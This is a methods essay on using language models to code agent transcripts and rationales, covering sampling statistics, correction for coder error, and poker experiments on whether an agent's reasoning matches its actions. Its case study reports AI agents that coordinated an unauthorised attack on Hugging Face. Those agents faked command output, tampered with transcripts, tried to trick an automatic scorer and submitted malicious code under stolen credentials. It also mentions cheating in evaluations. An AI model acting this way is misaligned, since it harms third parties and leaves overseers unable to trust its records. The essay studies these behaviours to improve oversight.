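Defaults in these tools affect which text reaches the model. *Transect* (2026), a program built on Scout for very long transcripts, has a fixed 800-character limit on the text of a task that one agent hands to another. The same limit on rationales would keep about 130 of the nearly 1,200 words that Payne's agents wrote per turn. Converting logs to a common format can also hide differences. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing. For example, a field named "rationale" could hold reasons given before the action in one study and after it in another.

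These tools are good at finding behavior nobody thought to look for. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the post that introduced Docent, describes how GPT-4o began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing a task, which a codebook written in advance would have missed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses model-based reading to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

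How accurately Docent or Scout finds a behaviour depends on the question and the model answering it, so a general accuracy score for either tool wouldn't mean much. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), for example, built a Scout scanner for flaws in written reasoning and tried three models as the reader. DeepSeek V4 Flash often returned output in an invalid format, and the researchers were still dissatisfied after many rounds of improvement with other settings, until they switched to Claude Opus 4.6. They then used it to read every agent's reasoning so that all measurements would be on the same scale. Using a single reader only partly ensures this, because the measurements still won't be fully comparable if it misjudges one model's style more often than another's.

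### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers used this approach on a log that no team of people could have read in time. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident was real, but the task resembled a simulation researcher's. The investigators wanted to know what about 1,200 agents had done over several days and what reasons the agents gave.

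The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed about 34 years to read them full-time. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, far above the cost of coding a war game.

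The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries in a stretch of transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another instance of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they didn't have time to absorb much of the output of three sweeps.

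#### What the sweeps missed

The sweep for transcript tampering led the investigators to 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a command, but it missed the faking by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this kind of tampering entirely. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but the investigators judged only three to six of them to be real. When they used the model to sort messages by purpose, it confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the automatic scorer so often that they merged the two categories.

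Some conclusions relied on very few transcripts. To find out whether agents understood that the attack fell outside their task, the investigators ran classifiers over random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. By the arithmetic above, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% with no cases in 30 transcripts, or about 26% with none in 10. These figures assume the classifiers missed no cases.

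The investigators also worried about their choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader. It made up around 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A reader from another model family would have reduced this risk, as it does in ordinary coding of rationales.

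#### How they tested whether the log was complete

Simulation researchers could most usefully copy the investigation's test for missing records. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On the second, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on around 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts selected by search covered only roughly 30% of the activity.

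OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected only for mentioning the board's address. In a new test of 100 random messages, the investigators matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. (The published breakdown of those 100 messages adds up to 101.) They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. One failure in 100 is compatible with agents outside the set having written nearly 5% of the messages, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not quite "well over".

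The transcripts were harder to read because they didn't record times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. In their test, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, enough to put events in the wrong order.

#### How the caveats got lost

The investigators also had the model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, but they warn that they had no time to inspect these tags carefully. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports the most common reason for joining but omits this warning and doesn't mention that the tagged agents all joined within one hour. About 700 agents took part, and those that joined earlier or later may have had other reasons.

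The published quotations are selective as well. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of original reasoning, while their private version had over a hundred. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked whether the excited language in the quotations was typical. A reply, apparently from one of the investigators, said that excitement seemed common but that they hadn't studied emotional language systematically. It added that they had looked more at moments when agents made large advances, which is when one would expect excitement.

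Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but they had only six days, which was too little time for that. Their openness about the errors makes the results easier to use.

### Why 658 decisions carry the information of about 65

A random sample of rationales gives a fair estimate for the log it came from, even if the texts are closely related. But researchers usually want to know how the model would reason in new games, and the turns of one run aren't independent evidence of that. Seventeen mentions of betrayal may all go back to one broken promise, as with Varn's repeated references to Osk's exercises. The two players' rationales are also related because both players share a scenario and a deadline.

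The *design effect* measures how much information this overlap costs. If each run contributes *m* decisions, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two decisions in the same run, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent decisions that would estimate a rate equally well. If ρ is 0, two turns from one run are no more alike than turns from different runs. Reading a second turn from a run adds nothing when ρ is 1, because the answer is the same for every turn in that run.

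Payne's tournament has 658 decisions in 21 games, an average of 31.3 per game. Payne doesn't publish ρ, so this example assumes 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 30.3 × 0.3, or about 10.1, and the 658 decisions provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The equivalent number is about 163 if ρ is 0.1 and about 41 if ρ is 0.5. ρ differs between codes, so researchers should estimate it from their own data. For example, a remark about the scenario's deadline may appear on every turn of a run, while arithmetic errors may be nearly independent from one turn to the next.

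The formula also shows where extra effort pays. All four plans below assume a ρ of 0.3:

| Plan | Decisions to read | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 21 games, every decision | 658 | 65 |
| 21 games, each twice as long | 1,316 | 67 |
| 42 games of the original length | 1,316 | 130 |
| 21 games, 5 random decisions from each | 105 | 48 |

Doubling the number of games doubles the information, but doubling their length adds almost nothing. A run of any length gives no more information than 1/ρ independent decisions, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. The last plan suits anyone short of time, since it gives nearly three quarters of the information for a sixth of the reading. Spacing out the five decisions helps further if neighbouring turns resemble each other most.

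More seeds are therefore more useful than more turns for estimating how often a model gives some reason. More turns are needed to study change over time, such as whether trust declines after turn 30, and they also help when ρ is close to zero. Neither makes up for a narrow choice of scenarios, because a hundred seeds of the same border dispute show only how a model argues about that dispute.

One of Payne's comparisons looks much less certain after this adjustment. He codes unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of Gemini's turns and 14% of Claude's, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the three models made equal numbers of decisions, each made about 219. Treating those decisions as independent gives the difference a margin of error of about 8 points. With a ρ of 0.3 and 13 games per model, each model's 219 decisions are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the margin grows to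 about 18 points, so the difference could be chance. The difference between Gemini and GPT-5.2, whose turns Payne never codes this way, still exceeds its margin of error.

### Correcting for the coder's errors

More runs reduce chance variation, but they don't correct for a coder that makes the same mistakes in every run. Those mistakes can be measured with *sensitivity*, which is how often the coder flags a feature when it is present, and *specificity*, which is how often the coder leaves it unflagged when it is absent. These are more useful for correcting a count than kappa, which combines both kinds of error into one number.

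Suppose a model reads 10,000 rationales for plans to deceive and flags 8% of them. A comparison with human coding puts its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 95%. Those figures sound respectable, but they imply the following:

| | Plan to deceive | No such plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The true rate is 4%, half of what the coder reports, and 60% of the flags are false. The feature is rare, so even a small error rate among the 9,600 innocent texts produces more flags than the 400 guilty ones can. The correction is

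true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75.

For rare features, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity estimate. If the researcher estimated the 95% specificity from 300 human-coded texts without the feature, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 92.5% to 97.5%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 0.7% to 7.1%. Reporting only "4%" would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

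Coding errors are more harmful when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose two agents both plan to deceive in 4% of their rationales, but the second writes in a more scheming style, which lowers the coder's specificity from 95% on the first agent's texts to 90% on the second's. The coder flags 8% of the first agent's rationales and 12.8% of the second's. With thousands of texts, this difference will be highly statistically significant even though it comes entirely from the coder's errors.

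#### How the choice of coder changes conclusions

If coders err in different ways, a researcher can change a result by changing the coder. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how much results can change this way, on tasks such as rating politeness, the ideology of news articles and hate speech. The name echoes "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one comes out significant. The study counts three kinds of wrong conclusion: finding a nonexistent effect, missing a real one, and getting an effect's direction backwards.

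A researcher free to choose any model and prompt could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases. Restricting the choice to the best models reduced this to 66.5%. Requiring at least two of the best models to produce the wrong conclusion reduced it only to 58.4%, so agreement between two strong models gives limited protection. These percentages measure how often a determined or unlucky researcher could get a wrong result, not how likely any given study is to be wrong. In 98.9% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt also gave the correct conclusion, but a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which combination that is.

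Researchers who fix the coder and the prompt before looking at the results aren't tempted to pick whichever ones give the result they prefer. Reporting the result under two or three other coders shows readers how much it depends on the choice of coder. Neither step removes an error that all the coders share, so people also have to code some of the texts.

#### Combining model codes with a human sample

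Two related methods use a small set of human codes to correct a large set of model codes, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. In the simplest version of *prediction-powered inference*, the researcher takes the model's average over all the texts and adds the average difference, human code minus model code, in a random sample that people have also coded. In the example above, the model flags 8% of the 10,000 rationales. If people code a random 500 of them and find plans to deceive in 20, while the model flagged 40 of the same 500, the average difference is −4 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 4%.

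The estimate is centred on the right value even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes it less precise. In this example, the margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.7 from using the 500 human codes alone. Refined versions of the method give an unreliable model less weight, which would reduce the margin to about 1.4. With a better model, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the margin falls to about 1.0 point, and people would have to code roughly 1,400 texts to do as well without the model.

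*Design-based supervised learning* applies the same idea text by text, so that the corrected codes can go into a regression, for example one that relates plans to deceive to the number of turns left. The researcher decides in advance the probability π with which people will code each text. A text that people didn't code keeps the model's code. For a text that they did, the corrected code is

model code + (human code − model code) / π.

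Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 rationales as containing a plan to deceive, and people code one in twenty (π = 0.05). Nineteen keep the code 1, and the one that people check gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19. That value has no meaning for a single rationale, but the 20 codes add up to zero, the correct total.

The selection probability π can differ between texts, so people can check half of the flagged rationales and 2% of the others, and dividing by π corrects for the uneven sampling. Every text must have some chance of selection, though, because if people never read any unflagged rationales, the estimate cannot account for the plans the model missed.

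Both methods treat the human codes as correct, so any misreading the human coders share will bias the estimate. The margins of error in these examples apply only to the 10,000 rationales in the log. To estimate how the agents would reason in new games, the researcher has to calculate the margin from the variation between runs. The sample size for that calculation is 21 games, even if 500 rationales from those games have been carefully coded.

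## Whether the rationale agrees with the action

A corrected count can show how often agents write that they fear an attack, but not whether they act accordingly. A test of *consistency* checks whether an agent's action agrees with its rationale. Consistency can fail at *derivation*, the step from the reasoning to a stated conclusion, or at *execution*, the step from that conclusion to the action.

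Suppose Varn's agent writes that Osk's exercises look harmless and that moving troops would only provoke a fight, but then sends two brigades. The error could be in derivation, where the agent concludes "I will send two brigades" despite its reasons, or in execution, where it concludes "I will stay put" but sends them anyway. A reader who compares only the reasons with the move can't tell these errors apart, and they need different fixes. An execution error may come from the answer format or the parser, while a derivation error is a problem with the reasoning itself.

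In a border dispute, it is hard to check whether an action follows from the stated reason, because two sensible readers can disagree about what to do if military exercises are harmless. In poker, readers can check more of this with arithmetic.

### Equity and pot odds

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player facing no bet can check, which costs nothing. *Equity* is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if the remaining cards came out with no more betting. *Pot odds* express the price of a call as a share of the pot it creates:

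pot odds = call / (pot + call).

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A hand with 42% equity wins an average of 25.2 of the 60 chips, so calling for 10 beats folding by an average of 15.2 chips. Ignoring later bets, calling is profitable whenever equity exceeds the pot odds. Whether to raise also depends on how the opponents would respond.

### Wang's poker experiment

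Yufeng Wang, in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (June 2026), used these quantities to test derivation and execution separately. Wang ran 200 hands with each of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes a reasoning trace by default. The same model filled all four seats at a table, and each seat had its own instructions:

- **Baseline:** reply with an action only.
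- **Step by step:** reason, write a tag such as "DECISION: call" on its own line, then give the action.
- **Persona:** play as a "tight-aggressive" player, and reply with an action only.
- **Rule supplied:** mentally compare equity with pot odds, and reply with an action only.

Every player began every hand with 10,000 chips. For each decision, the software estimated the player's equity from 500 random simulations. The reference action was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang presents this rule as a fixed standard for comparison, not as optimal poker.

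To examine derivation, Wang ran further games in which all four players had to write labelled lines for their equity, pot odds, rule and decision before acting. Haiku played 150 of these hands (2,032 decisions) and DeepSeek played 200 (2,036 decisions).

### Why one model scored both 26% and 0.7%

Wang measured execution with two parsers. One searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the conclusion. The other read the decision tag. For each parser, the table gives the share of conclusions that contradicted the action and the share of replies in which the parser found a conclusion.

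| Model | Contradictions, free text | Replies parsed | Contradictions, tag | Replies parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase parser makes errors because agents mention actions they don't intend to take. For example, an agent might write, "I should raise here. With a weaker hand it would be best to call," and then raise. The parser records "call", so the software counts a false contradiction. Wang concludes that agents almost always do what they say they will do, and that most of the apparent contradictions are parsing errors.

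That explanation is plausible, but the published confidence intervals imply that Haiku's 26.4% comes from about 190 decisions and its 0.7% from about 1,900, so the two parsers didn't read the same replies. The larger sample fits the later run with labelled lines, in which case the prompt differed too. Gemini's samples are closer in size, at roughly 350 and 440. Running both parsers over the same tagged replies would show how often the phrase parser misreads a conclusion.

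*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) addresses a related question, whether a model's reasoning acknowledges something that influenced its answer. It compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. They found an acknowledgement in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases, and for one model the gap between classifiers reached 30.6 percentage points.

Agreement between the tag and the action is also easy to achieve, because a model that has just written "DECISION: call" only has to repeat the word in its action. The tag rarely contradicts the action, so it is a dependable record of what the agent chose, but it can still contradict the paragraphs above it.

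DeepSeek-Reasoner's results show another limit. The model returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase parser found a conclusion in only three of its answers. In the run with labelled lines, 38% of its replies had no usable tag. The model sometimes ended its turn before writing one, even though Wang had raised its output limit to 8,192 tokens. Wang left those replies out, so the 1.4% covers only the other 1,261 decisions. The excluded replies may include many of the hands that took the most thought.

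### Wrong inputs, misapplied rules and close calls

Of Haiku's 2,032 decisions with labelled lines, 1,928 were complete enough to use, and 62.1% of those matched the reference action. Wang could classify 653 of the 731 that didn't match.

| Source of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | 37.8% | The agent's equity was more than 0.15 away from the software's estimate |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | The numbers were plausible and the rule correct, but the decision didn't follow from them |
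| Borderline case | 28.8% | The equity was close to a threshold |

Of these, only the misapplied rules are clear failures to derive the action from the rationale. An agent that overestimates its equity and raises has reasoned consistently from a false premise. Some borderline cases may not be the agent's errors, because with 500 simulations the equity estimate has a margin of error of up to about 4 percentage points, nearly as wide as the 5-point band that separates a call from a raise.

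In one misapplication from the log, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it wrote out set the threshold for raising at 0.217, so it should have raised. It called instead, writing that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents."

If the rule is the standard, the call does not follow from the rationale. But the rationale contains a second, verbal argument, that a marginal hand against several opponents doesn't merit a raise, and the call does follow from that. Haiku may have let the verbal argument override the numerical one. However, the verbal argument appears after the decision in the log, so it may instead be a justification for a call that Haiku had already chosen.

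Haiku copied the rule in such cases word for word from the prompt, although Wang describes them as an agent contradicting its own rule. The rule is also crude, because the pot odds are 0 when a player can check, so it calls for a raise with any hand above 5% equity. Few competent players would do that. Some misapplications may therefore show a model following its general knowledge of poker instead of an instruction.

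#### The cautious direction

All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications (99.5%) were cautious, meaning that Haiku called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. In these cases its stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by an average of 0.19, so the comparisons weren't close. Wang argues that an agent unable to compare the numbers would err about equally in both directions, and attributes the pattern to hedging.

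This argument works only if the rule left similar room for error in both directions. When the rule requires a raise, any departure from it is cautious by definition, and it requires a raise in nearly every situation where checking is free. Wang doesn't report how often the rule required a raise overall, so the 99.5% could largely reflect the rule itself.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. Wang compared the labelled prompt with one that also told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats and raise "even with a weak-looking hand." Two Haiku agents played with each version at the same table. Over 150 hands, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Telling the agent to trust the comparison wouldn't help this much if it couldn't compare two numbers, so many of the failures must have come from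 overriding the rule.

DeepSeek misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its usable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. The missing replies probably don't explain the difference, since about a quarter of them would have to contain misapplications to bring DeepSeek up to Haiku's rate. Just over half of DeepSeek's classified errors came from wrong equity estimates.

Wang also reports that supplying the rule didn't reliably improve adherence to it. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions with the rule supplied and 61.0% when it reasoned step by step. But the supplied rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while under the reference rule only a raise was correct once the margin passed 0.05. An agent could therefore follow its prompt on every hand and still score poorly.

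### When a model judges consistency

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured consistency without tags. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare each agent's reasoning with its final action and give a score of 0 if the reasoning pointed to a different action, 1 if it was mixed, and 2 if it fully supported the action. The average scores of five models in two versions of poker ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Dai and colleagues interpret averages below 2 as evidence of a "knowing–doing gap".

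These averages don't show how often the agents contradicted themselves. A score of 1.85 could mean that 7.5% of the traces flatly contradict the action, or that 15% are mixed and none contradict it. The samples are also small. With 20 traces per model and three judgements of each, the difference between 1.87 and 1.85 is one point out of 120.

To validate the judge, the researchers used GPT-5 to produce 20 professional-style traces, and the judge gave all of them full marks. A judge that gave full marks to everything would also pass this test. The researchers had earlier tried the judge on good, medium and poor examples, but they revised its instructions until it reproduced the scores they wanted, so those examples aren't an independent check. A better test would include new traces with known contradictions.

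Two examples in the paper show how easily readers can misjudge consistency. According to the main text, Qwen2.5-3B reasons that folding is best and then raises. In the printed trace, however, it calls its hand decent, concludes that a raise is optimal, and raises. Its reasoning is poor poker (it calls a two of clubs and a ten of hearts a "suited connector", though they are neither suited nor adjacent), but its action follows from that reasoning.

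In the other example, GPT-4o holds a king and a ten. It argues mostly for folding, concludes that the best decision is to call, and then folds. Dai and colleagues list heuristic reasoning and factual misunderstanding as its faults, but not the contradiction. Derivation and execution both fail here, but the failures cancel out, so the action agrees with most of the reasoning. A single score for the whole trace can't show that both steps failed and cancelled out.

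A judge can also miss a contradiction that takes arithmetic to find. It might well give full marks to Haiku's call with 0.42 equity, because the closing sentence supports a call and sounds sensible. Knowing the action can bias a judge, as it can bias a coder. A researcher can instead hide both the conclusion and the action, ask the judge which action the remaining text supports, and have software compare the judge's answer with the actual action.

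### Crises and negotiations without a reference action

Some of the poker method still works when nobody can calculate the right move. Checking execution requires only a tag. To check derivation, the researcher can use the prompt to ask the agent to commit to a condition, such as "I will withdraw if Osk ends its exercises", and have the engine check whether the agent keeps to it. The researcher can also check premises that the engine stores, such as troop numbers. But when another language model plays Osk, the engine has no correct value for Osk's intentions, so a misjudgement of them is much harder to identify than a wrong equity estimate.

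Most reasoning in a crisis contains no such condition. In Payne's nuclear tournament, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn escalated to 850, the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Payne presents this as self-awareness that didn't produce restraint. But the reasoning doesn't contradict the action, because an agent can recognise a risk and accept it, and Claude doesn't say in the quoted text how much risk would be too much. A judge who marked the turn as inconsistent would be applying their own threshold.

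The poker result about caution may not hold in other settings either. Wang conjectures that a similar tendency towards caution could make agents in social simulations depart from their assigned personas. But Payne's agents, which were different models in a very different game, never made even a symbolic concession.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions, private rationales and messages of 11 models and 50 people across 24 games that mix cooperation with competition. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the players, scored the rationales. The best models outperformed people on the tasks, but people's actions, rationales and messages were more consistent with one another.

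That result seems to concern the quality of the three outputs more than whether their contents agree. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, people scored 72 for actions, 70 for reasoning and 68 for communication, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 85, 94 and 50. The closer human scores show that people did about equally well at all three, but not that any particular person acted on the reasons they gave.

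Xie and colleagues accept that a rationale may not reflect the model's internal computation, but argue that an agent still deserves attention if it says it intends to cooperate and then defects. What the defection means depends on whether the agent stated that intention privately or to a rival.

### Deceiving a rival

An agent that lies to a rival may be perfectly consistent, because its private rationale can explain both the lie and the action. In these invented turns, Varn's public message differs from its action every time:

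| Private rationale | Public message | Action | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Promise to withdraw, then take the bridge." | "We will withdraw." | Takes the bridge | Deception, with a consistent rationale |
| "Threaten an attack to deter Osk, but stay put." | "We will attack." | Stays put | A bluff, with a consistent rationale |
| "Keep our promise and withdraw." | "We will withdraw." | Takes the bridge | An inconsistent rationale, and no evidence of a plan to deceive |

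The last turn would look like treachery to Osk, but a researcher should first suspect a parsing error, an accident or an execution failure. Counting all three turns as "inconsistent" would group successful strategy with malfunction.

Payne uses "signal-action consistency" for agreement between the public signal and the action. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals in 72–75% of cases, and Gemini's in 50%. These figures measure how far a rival could rely on each model's signals, subject to the earlier doubt about accidents such as the one on turn 19. They don't measure how often the private rationales agreed with the actions. When Claude signalled 175 and then chose 850, its signal was badly misleading, but its private rationale, which cited a catastrophic territorial and military position, agreed with the action.

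A gap between signal and action can also be hard to interpret without the private rationale. On turn 18 of the Regime Survival game, GPT-5.2 did far less than it had signalled. It may have been bluffing, or it may have written its signal and then chosen a milder action. The private rationale for that turn might show whether it had planned to bluff.

### Why agreement doesn't establish cause

Even if every conclusion in a log follows from its reasons and every action follows from its conclusion, the reasons may have played no part in the choice. A model can write an argument to fit an action already chosen, as it did for the regenerated reasons in Magistrali and Shani's study, and a model that argues well will produce a very consistent log. A rationale can also be accurate in what it states but omit the deciding consideration.

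Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a model's preference can settle long before the model states a decision in its reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning trace at many points and made it choose a move immediately. At the median, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

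At the last point tested, the forced choice always matched the model's actual move. A reader of the finished trace would therefore see an argument, a conclusion and a matching action, but no sign that the preference had settled hundreds of words before the conclusion. The text is still relevant, because the earlier reasoning may have formed the preference, and the model's choice usually changed when Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence favouring another move.

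## Whether a rationale reports what produced the decision

Suppose Varn's agent writes that Osk's exercises may hide an attack, and then sends two brigades to the river. The action is consistent with the reason, but if the agent would have sent the brigades even without the exercises, the exercises didn't produce the decision. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the decision. A researcher can check consistency by reading the log, but faithfulness depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which the log of a single run doesn't contain.

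No rationale could report everything, since a model performs billions of calculations for each word. A workable standard is that it should mention the considerations that made a difference, meaning those whose removal would have changed the action or made it much less likely. A rationale can fall short of this in three ways:

- **Omission.** Varn's agent moves because territory counts on turn 10, and doesn't mention turn 10.
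- **Invention.** It cites Osk's exercises, which made no difference.
- **Writing for an expected reader.** It gives whichever reasons readers tend to approve of, such as preserving the peace.

Writing for a reader usually involves omission or invention too, but it pushes the errors in one direction, so they don't average out when someone counts reasons across thousands of rationales.

People also misreport the causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none gave its position as a reason. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then sometimes handed them the rejected photograph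 by sleight of hand. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This effect is called *choice blindness*. In both experiments, the researchers could detect the error because they controlled the true cause. Researchers can use the same method on models, though models may misreport for quite different reasons.

### Payne's argument from order

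Payne takes up this problem in a methodological note on his nuclear tournament. He asks whether the models' rationales inform their decisions or only rationalise them afterwards. His answer relies mainly on the order in which the models write:

1. The model writes its reflection first, then its forecast, then its decision.
2. The engine passes each text word for word to the later phases.
3. The model therefore can't look at its decision while it writes its reasons.
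4. The consistency statement also forces it to reconcile its action with its forecast.
5. The reasoning is therefore more than a justification after the fact.

The first two steps correctly describe the software. The second matters because text in the prompt can influence what the model writes next.

The third step is true only of the written decision. A model's training, its assigned character or the scenario can give it a strong tendency towards an action before it writes anything. Suppose a model would answer the first-strike scenario with a nuclear threat in 95 of 100 replays, whatever it had written beforehand. Its reflection would still come first, and would probably be about the danger of waiting, because the scenario emphasizes that danger. Every condition in Payne's argument would hold, but the reflection would have had almost no effect on the decision. A reasoning model could also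 have decided in a hidden trace before writing its reflection, as noted earlier.

The fourth step weakens the argument. Payne states that the models produce the consistency statement in the same request as the decision, and he lists both it and the private rationale after the action choice. If the models wrote in that order, the argument doesn't apply to either text, although these two explain the models' actions most directly. GPT-5.2's passage about strikes "strictly limited to military targets" comes from its rationale for an action, not from a reflection.

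So the order of writing shows that the reflection and the forecast could have influenced the decision, but not that they did. Separate evidence suggests that writing can affect a decision, since GPT-4o became far less cooperative when it had to write out reasoning steps first. But that experiment shows only that the writing changed the choice, and the written reasoning could still be an inaccurate account of why the model made it.

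### Payne's evidence on both sides

Besides order, Payne cites three patterns as signs that reasoning informs decisions, and one as a sign that it doesn't.

The first pattern is that models with more accurate forecasts won more games. Claude forecast most accurately and won eight of twelve games, GPT-5.2 was second on both measures with six wins, and Gemini was last with four. But three models would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. The pattern also doesn't hold in the games with deadlines, where Claude won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that writing the forecast affected play, because a model with a good internal estimate of its opponent could play well without writing it down.

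Payne also points out that Claude named a limit to its escalation, 850 on the hidden scale, and kept to it. This is useful to anyone who wants to predict Claude's conduct, but it shows only that Claude's statement and behaviour were consistent. A stable disposition to stop at 850 would produce both.

The gaps between signals and actions are also systematic. But signals are public moves, and a model can bluff systematically whatever its private rationales contain.

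Payne observes that in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 recognised that its position was deteriorating and still chose restraint. He treats this as strategic reasoning that the model didn't act on. But in one passage he quotes, GPT-5.2 gives its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment," which is a stated reason to hold back. This suggests that the mismatch is partly between GPT-5.2's action and what Payne thinks the position required.

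His explanation, a trained preference for restraint, makes it harder to tell whether the stated reasons are faithful. The same training could have produced both the restraint and the sentences about avoiding a spiral, without the sentences contributing to the decision.

Payne says that GPT-5.2's reasoning and behaviour came closer together under a deadline, because it reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat and then escalated to strategic nuclear war. However, accidents, not GPT-5.2's choices, took its actions to that level. The actions it chose were still extreme enough to fit its reasoning about defeat, so a weaker version of the claim still holds. But the deadline was in the prompt and could have affected the text and the action separately.

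### The "instrumental" claim in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros go further and say they demonstrate that the models' reasoning is "instrumental to their decisions". They consider whether the rationales could be justifications after the fact, or *spandrels*, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function. They reject both possibilities because, they argue, thinking and writing are a single activity for a language model, so writing the rationale is how the model reaches its decision.

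This premise has two weaknesses. One of the players, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generates a reasoning trace by default, and the researchers did not change its settings, so it may have chosen its move before it began the rationale. A player without a trace, such as GPT-4o mini, uses both its rationale and the prompt when it picks the final letter. The prompt contains the payoffs and the history of the match, so the history can affect the move without passing through the rationale.

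The researchers also argue from correlations. If the rationales were by-products, they say, there would be no reason to expect systematic links with the moves. This table shows how often Gemini cooperated when its rationale did and didn't mention how long the match might last:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Horizon mentioned | Horizon not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
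| 10% | 87.21% of 696 | 85.30% of 381 | +1.9 points |
| 25% | 62.50% of 120 | 81.63% of 98 | −19.1 points |
| 75% | 0.68% of 146 | 0% of 2 | +0.7 points |
| 10%, with a random player reintroduced each phase | 93.43% of 213 | 13.64% of 22 | +79.8 points |

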